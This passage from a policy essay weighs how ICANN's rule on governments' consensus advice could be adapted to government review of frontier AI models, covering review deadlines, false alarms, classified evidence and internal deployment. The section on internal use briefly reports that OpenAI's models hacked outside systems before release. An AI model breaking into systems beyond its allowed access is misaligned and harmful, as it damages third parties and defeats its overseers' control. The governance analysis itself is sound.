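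The faster groups can also learn from formal standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares formal standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies' frameworks appeared quickly and address frontier dangers directly, while ISO reviews its standards only every five years. But the frameworks often don't define risk or explain why a threshold is set where it is, and standards bodies have decades of practice at both.

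If Roberts and Ziosi are right, governments would do more than advise, because their testers would help write the detailed methods. A committee of governments that advised only ISO would mostly discuss matters after the urgent decisions had been made elsewhere.

Governments can change advice without amending a law, which is an advantage when technology moves quickly. Mueller and Yoo cite SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that reportedly needed far less computation, and commentators called the threshold obsolete. Other analysts dispute how little DeepSeek used, but a number in a statute would have been awkward to correct either way.

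### Mok and Bekele on ICANN as a model

In early 2026, two people with long experience of ICANN argued about its relevance to AI. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who sits on ICANN's nominating committee, argued against copying it in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, because he thinks internet governance grew out of conditions that won't return. The internet was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its role, and the engineers who had built the system were there to run it.

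Domain names also suited a shared institution. Each name has to be unique, so somebody must keep a single list. A fee on each name pays for the body that keeps the list and for the meetings where people argue about it. AI has no such list, and Mok doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". The one lesson he would apply to AI is that decisions should come from the bottom up and power should be shared, which he doesn't see happening.

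Sophia Bekele, founder of DotConnectAfrica, which lost its bid for .africa, replied in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* on CircleID. She thought Mok was proposing ICANN as a model. He answered in the comments on 7 March that he had argued the opposite. Five days later she welcomed the clarification, but noted that he had called ICANN a "potential model" in a July 2024 post. So neither of them wants to model an AI institution on ICANN.

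Her evidence is still useful. She counts more than a dozen independent reviews since the 2012 round and argues that winning one often brings no remedy. Dot Registry won its case, and ICANN had to pay $235,000 in fees, but the company still didn't get .inc, .llc or .llp. The .persiangulf case ended after eleven years, when it turned out that the company behind it had been dissolved in 2018.

Bekele is describing a system that ruled against her, and her own case is weaker than she suggests. DotConnectAfrica did get a fresh evaluation, and Amazon got the .amazon domain. The arbitrators judge only how the Board reached a decision, so an applicant can win the arbitration and still lose on the merits. Her complaint about delay is much harder to answer, especially for AI, because a ruling five years after a model's release would concern a product that hardly anyone still used.

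Mok and Bekele disagree partly because they are judging different things. Bucknall and colleagues use a distinction from political science between three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is open and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the results serve people well. Mok credits ICANN mainly with input legitimacy, because civil society took part from the beginning. Bekele's complaints are about process and results.

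A GAC-style committee would improve the inputs to AI standards, and a duty to publish reasons would improve the process, but neither guarantees a good result. The fix to ChatGPT Agent produced an excellent result with almost no public process. People will accept that for a software flaw, but they are less likely to accept a private decision to release a model that several governments think is dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues cite the argument that a poor process can discredit both the inputs and the results, so even a safe decision may not reassure anyone if nobody can check it.

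### ICANN's rule on a 30-day clock

Suppose the planned frontier authority has a board of 15 and copies ICANN's rule on consensus advice. Ten governments advise it, the same number as belong to the international network of testing institutes. Developers have agreed by contract to give the institutes 30 days of access before release and to follow the board's decisions.

Rejecting the governments' advice takes 60 per cent of the 15 members, or nine votes, and any seven members can block a rejection. An ordinary majority would be eight, so the special rule changes the result only when exactly eight members want to reject the advice.

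The first problem is time. The 30 days match the limit in the June executive order, though an earlier draft allowed 90, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. If testers report on day 20, governments agree on advice by day 24 and the board votes to reject it on day 27, three days remain for the required talks, and ICANN's rule sets no deadline for those.

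If the developer may release the model on day 31 anyway, it has no reason to negotiate. If it must wait for the board's final decision, the talks could delay the release for months. Applicants for domain endings must wait for a final board decision.

Governments would also have to advise much faster. The GAC issued communiqués from three meetings in 2026. On that schedule, only about a quarter of 30-day reviews would include the last day of a meeting.

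#### Two institutes report the same dangerous ability

Suppose CAISI and UK AISI each find that a new model can break into well-defended company networks, and the other eight governments have not tested it. If none of the eight formally objects, the two findings can go to the board as consensus advice, and the board needs nine votes to reject it. If one objects, for whatever reason, the board can reject the advice with eight votes and does not have to negotiate.

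Consensus suits the advice governments give at ICANN, which is mostly about what they want. A test result, though, is a factual claim, and an objection from a country that hasn't run the test isn't evidence that the result is wrong. Matching results from two institutes should therefore be enough to trigger the nine-vote rule, at least for a short delay.

The two tests would have to be separate. If each institute has a 10% chance of a false alarm and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same model 1% of the time. If they use the same faulty set of tasks, both could be wrong nearly 10% of the time. A joint exercise, like the July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, should therefore count as one test.

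Adding testers raises the risk of false alarms. If all ten institutes tested every model and any two alarms were enough, a harmless model would set off at least two 26% of the time. Requiring three alarms would reduce that to 7%. The board could also name two institutes before testing starts and let the rest try to repeat any alarming result.

#### The developer's home state objects

If nine governments want a delay but the developer's home country formally objects, the advice would lose its special protection under ICANN's rule. The United States might well object if it regarded the model as important to national security. Since most leading developers are American, one government could weaken the advice about most of the important models.

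If the home state agrees with other governments that a model is dangerous, the developer will probably listen whatever the board does, because the state can use its own laws. Other governments' advice therefore matters most when the home state disagrees with them, which is when ICANN's version of the rule helps them least.

One remedy is to ignore the home state's objection unless a second government joins it. This would help only a little, since a powerful state can usually find an ally. Requiring the objecting state to explain its objection in writing would be more useful. It may have a good reason, such as a fix the others haven't seen, and if it has none, the board will notice. The developer deserves some protection too, because governments with their own AI companies might welcome an excuse to slow down an American one. A fixed limit on delay would reduce that temptation.

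#### The evidence is classified

Suppose the advice rests on a classified hacking test, and only four of the 15 board members have the security clearance to see the results. Rejecting the advice takes nine votes. If the other eleven abstain because they feel unable to judge, the board cannot reject it, and governments could win any dispute by classifying their evidence. If the eleven vote against advice they can't check, they can reject it without the vote of anyone who has seen the results.

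A reasonable remedy is to let the cleared members decide whether the evidence supports the advice, with sixty per cent of them needed to reject it. If there are four, that means three votes. Because the group is so small, a second institute with access to the same material should repeat the test before they vote. Governments should also publish a summary of the ability, how far the model exceeded the threshold and how certain the testers are. After the .africa ruling, it would be strange to design a new system in which governments could give advice without reasons. The developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, since a fix is often the quickest way to end the dispute.

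Some cases are too urgent for any of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set the standards, and that the government have an emergency power to step in when an imminent threat develops faster than the standards can address it. Courts would promptly review any use of that power. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so they are better placed than most board members to check a secret claim. But a government that used this power would no longer be only advising.

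#### The model is already in use inside the company

The executive order's review comes just before a developer shares a model with trusted partners. If a company first used the model internally for five months, to write software or help build its successor, the review would cover only the last month.

ICANN's rule doesn't fit this case. It applies when the Board is about to act against governments' advice, but here the board has nothing to decide, because the company needs nobody's permission to use its own model. A domain ending does little good or harm until it opens to the public, whereas an AI model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked outside systems.

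The trigger would have to be an earlier event, such as the model's first use on real work inside the company or a set score on the company's own tests. The remedy would also have to change, because a board can't sensibly tell a company to delay something it is already doing. The board can instead ask for limits while the talks continue, such as no internet access, closer monitoring or no work on the next model.

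### A version of the rule that could work

Much of ICANN's rule is still worth keeping in light of these cases. Governments should still get notice and give written reasons for their advice, and the board should give them written reasons if it rejects that advice. The nine-vote threshold does no harm, but it matters less than what happens during the dispute.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what each test result can lead to, such as proceeding, strengthening the safeguards, withholding the release or stopping development. This makes it harder for a developer to argue for a lenient consequence once the score is known, or for a government to demand a harsh one. It also allows something between full release and none. OpenAI accepted a limited first release of GPT-5.6, so companies can agree to such a compromise in some circumstances.

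| Question | ICANN's rule | A version for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| When must the board tell governments? | When a proposal raises public policy issues | When staff start using the model for real work, or it reaches a set score |
| Whose advice needs nine votes to reject? | All governments, with no formal objection | Two institutes with separate tests |
| How long can talks last? | No limit | 14 days |
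| What happens if talks fail? | The Board makes a final decision, with no date set | Release to vetted customers only, for up to 60 days |
| What if the evidence is secret? | No provision | Cleared members vote, and governments publish a summary |

The exact numbers are open to argument, but with these, two institutes and seven board members could keep a model from the general public for another 74 days if the talks began when the 30-day review ended. After that, the limit would end unless eight members voted to keep it. Governments could use the 74 days to confirm a finding or pass a law, but they would need a majority of the board to stop a release for longer. Their role would still be advisory, though strong. A company would reasonably object that 74 days is a long time when a rival may launch a better model in the meantime, so the trigger should be a serious ability, not just any disagreement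 about a test.

ICANN's rule needs less change for deciding how to write a test than for deciding what to do about one model. If governments want a hacking test to allow fifty attempts instead of ten, the board can take some months to answer without holding up anyone's product. The danger, as governments found in Bali, is that the old rule stays in force for as long as the talks last. An easy solution is for testers to run both versions in the meantime and report both scores, so that the board can discuss results rather than predictions.

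Even this version works only for companies that have signed the contract. If a developer left, the board could do little except announce the departure. A government that couldn't accept this limit would need to pass a law.
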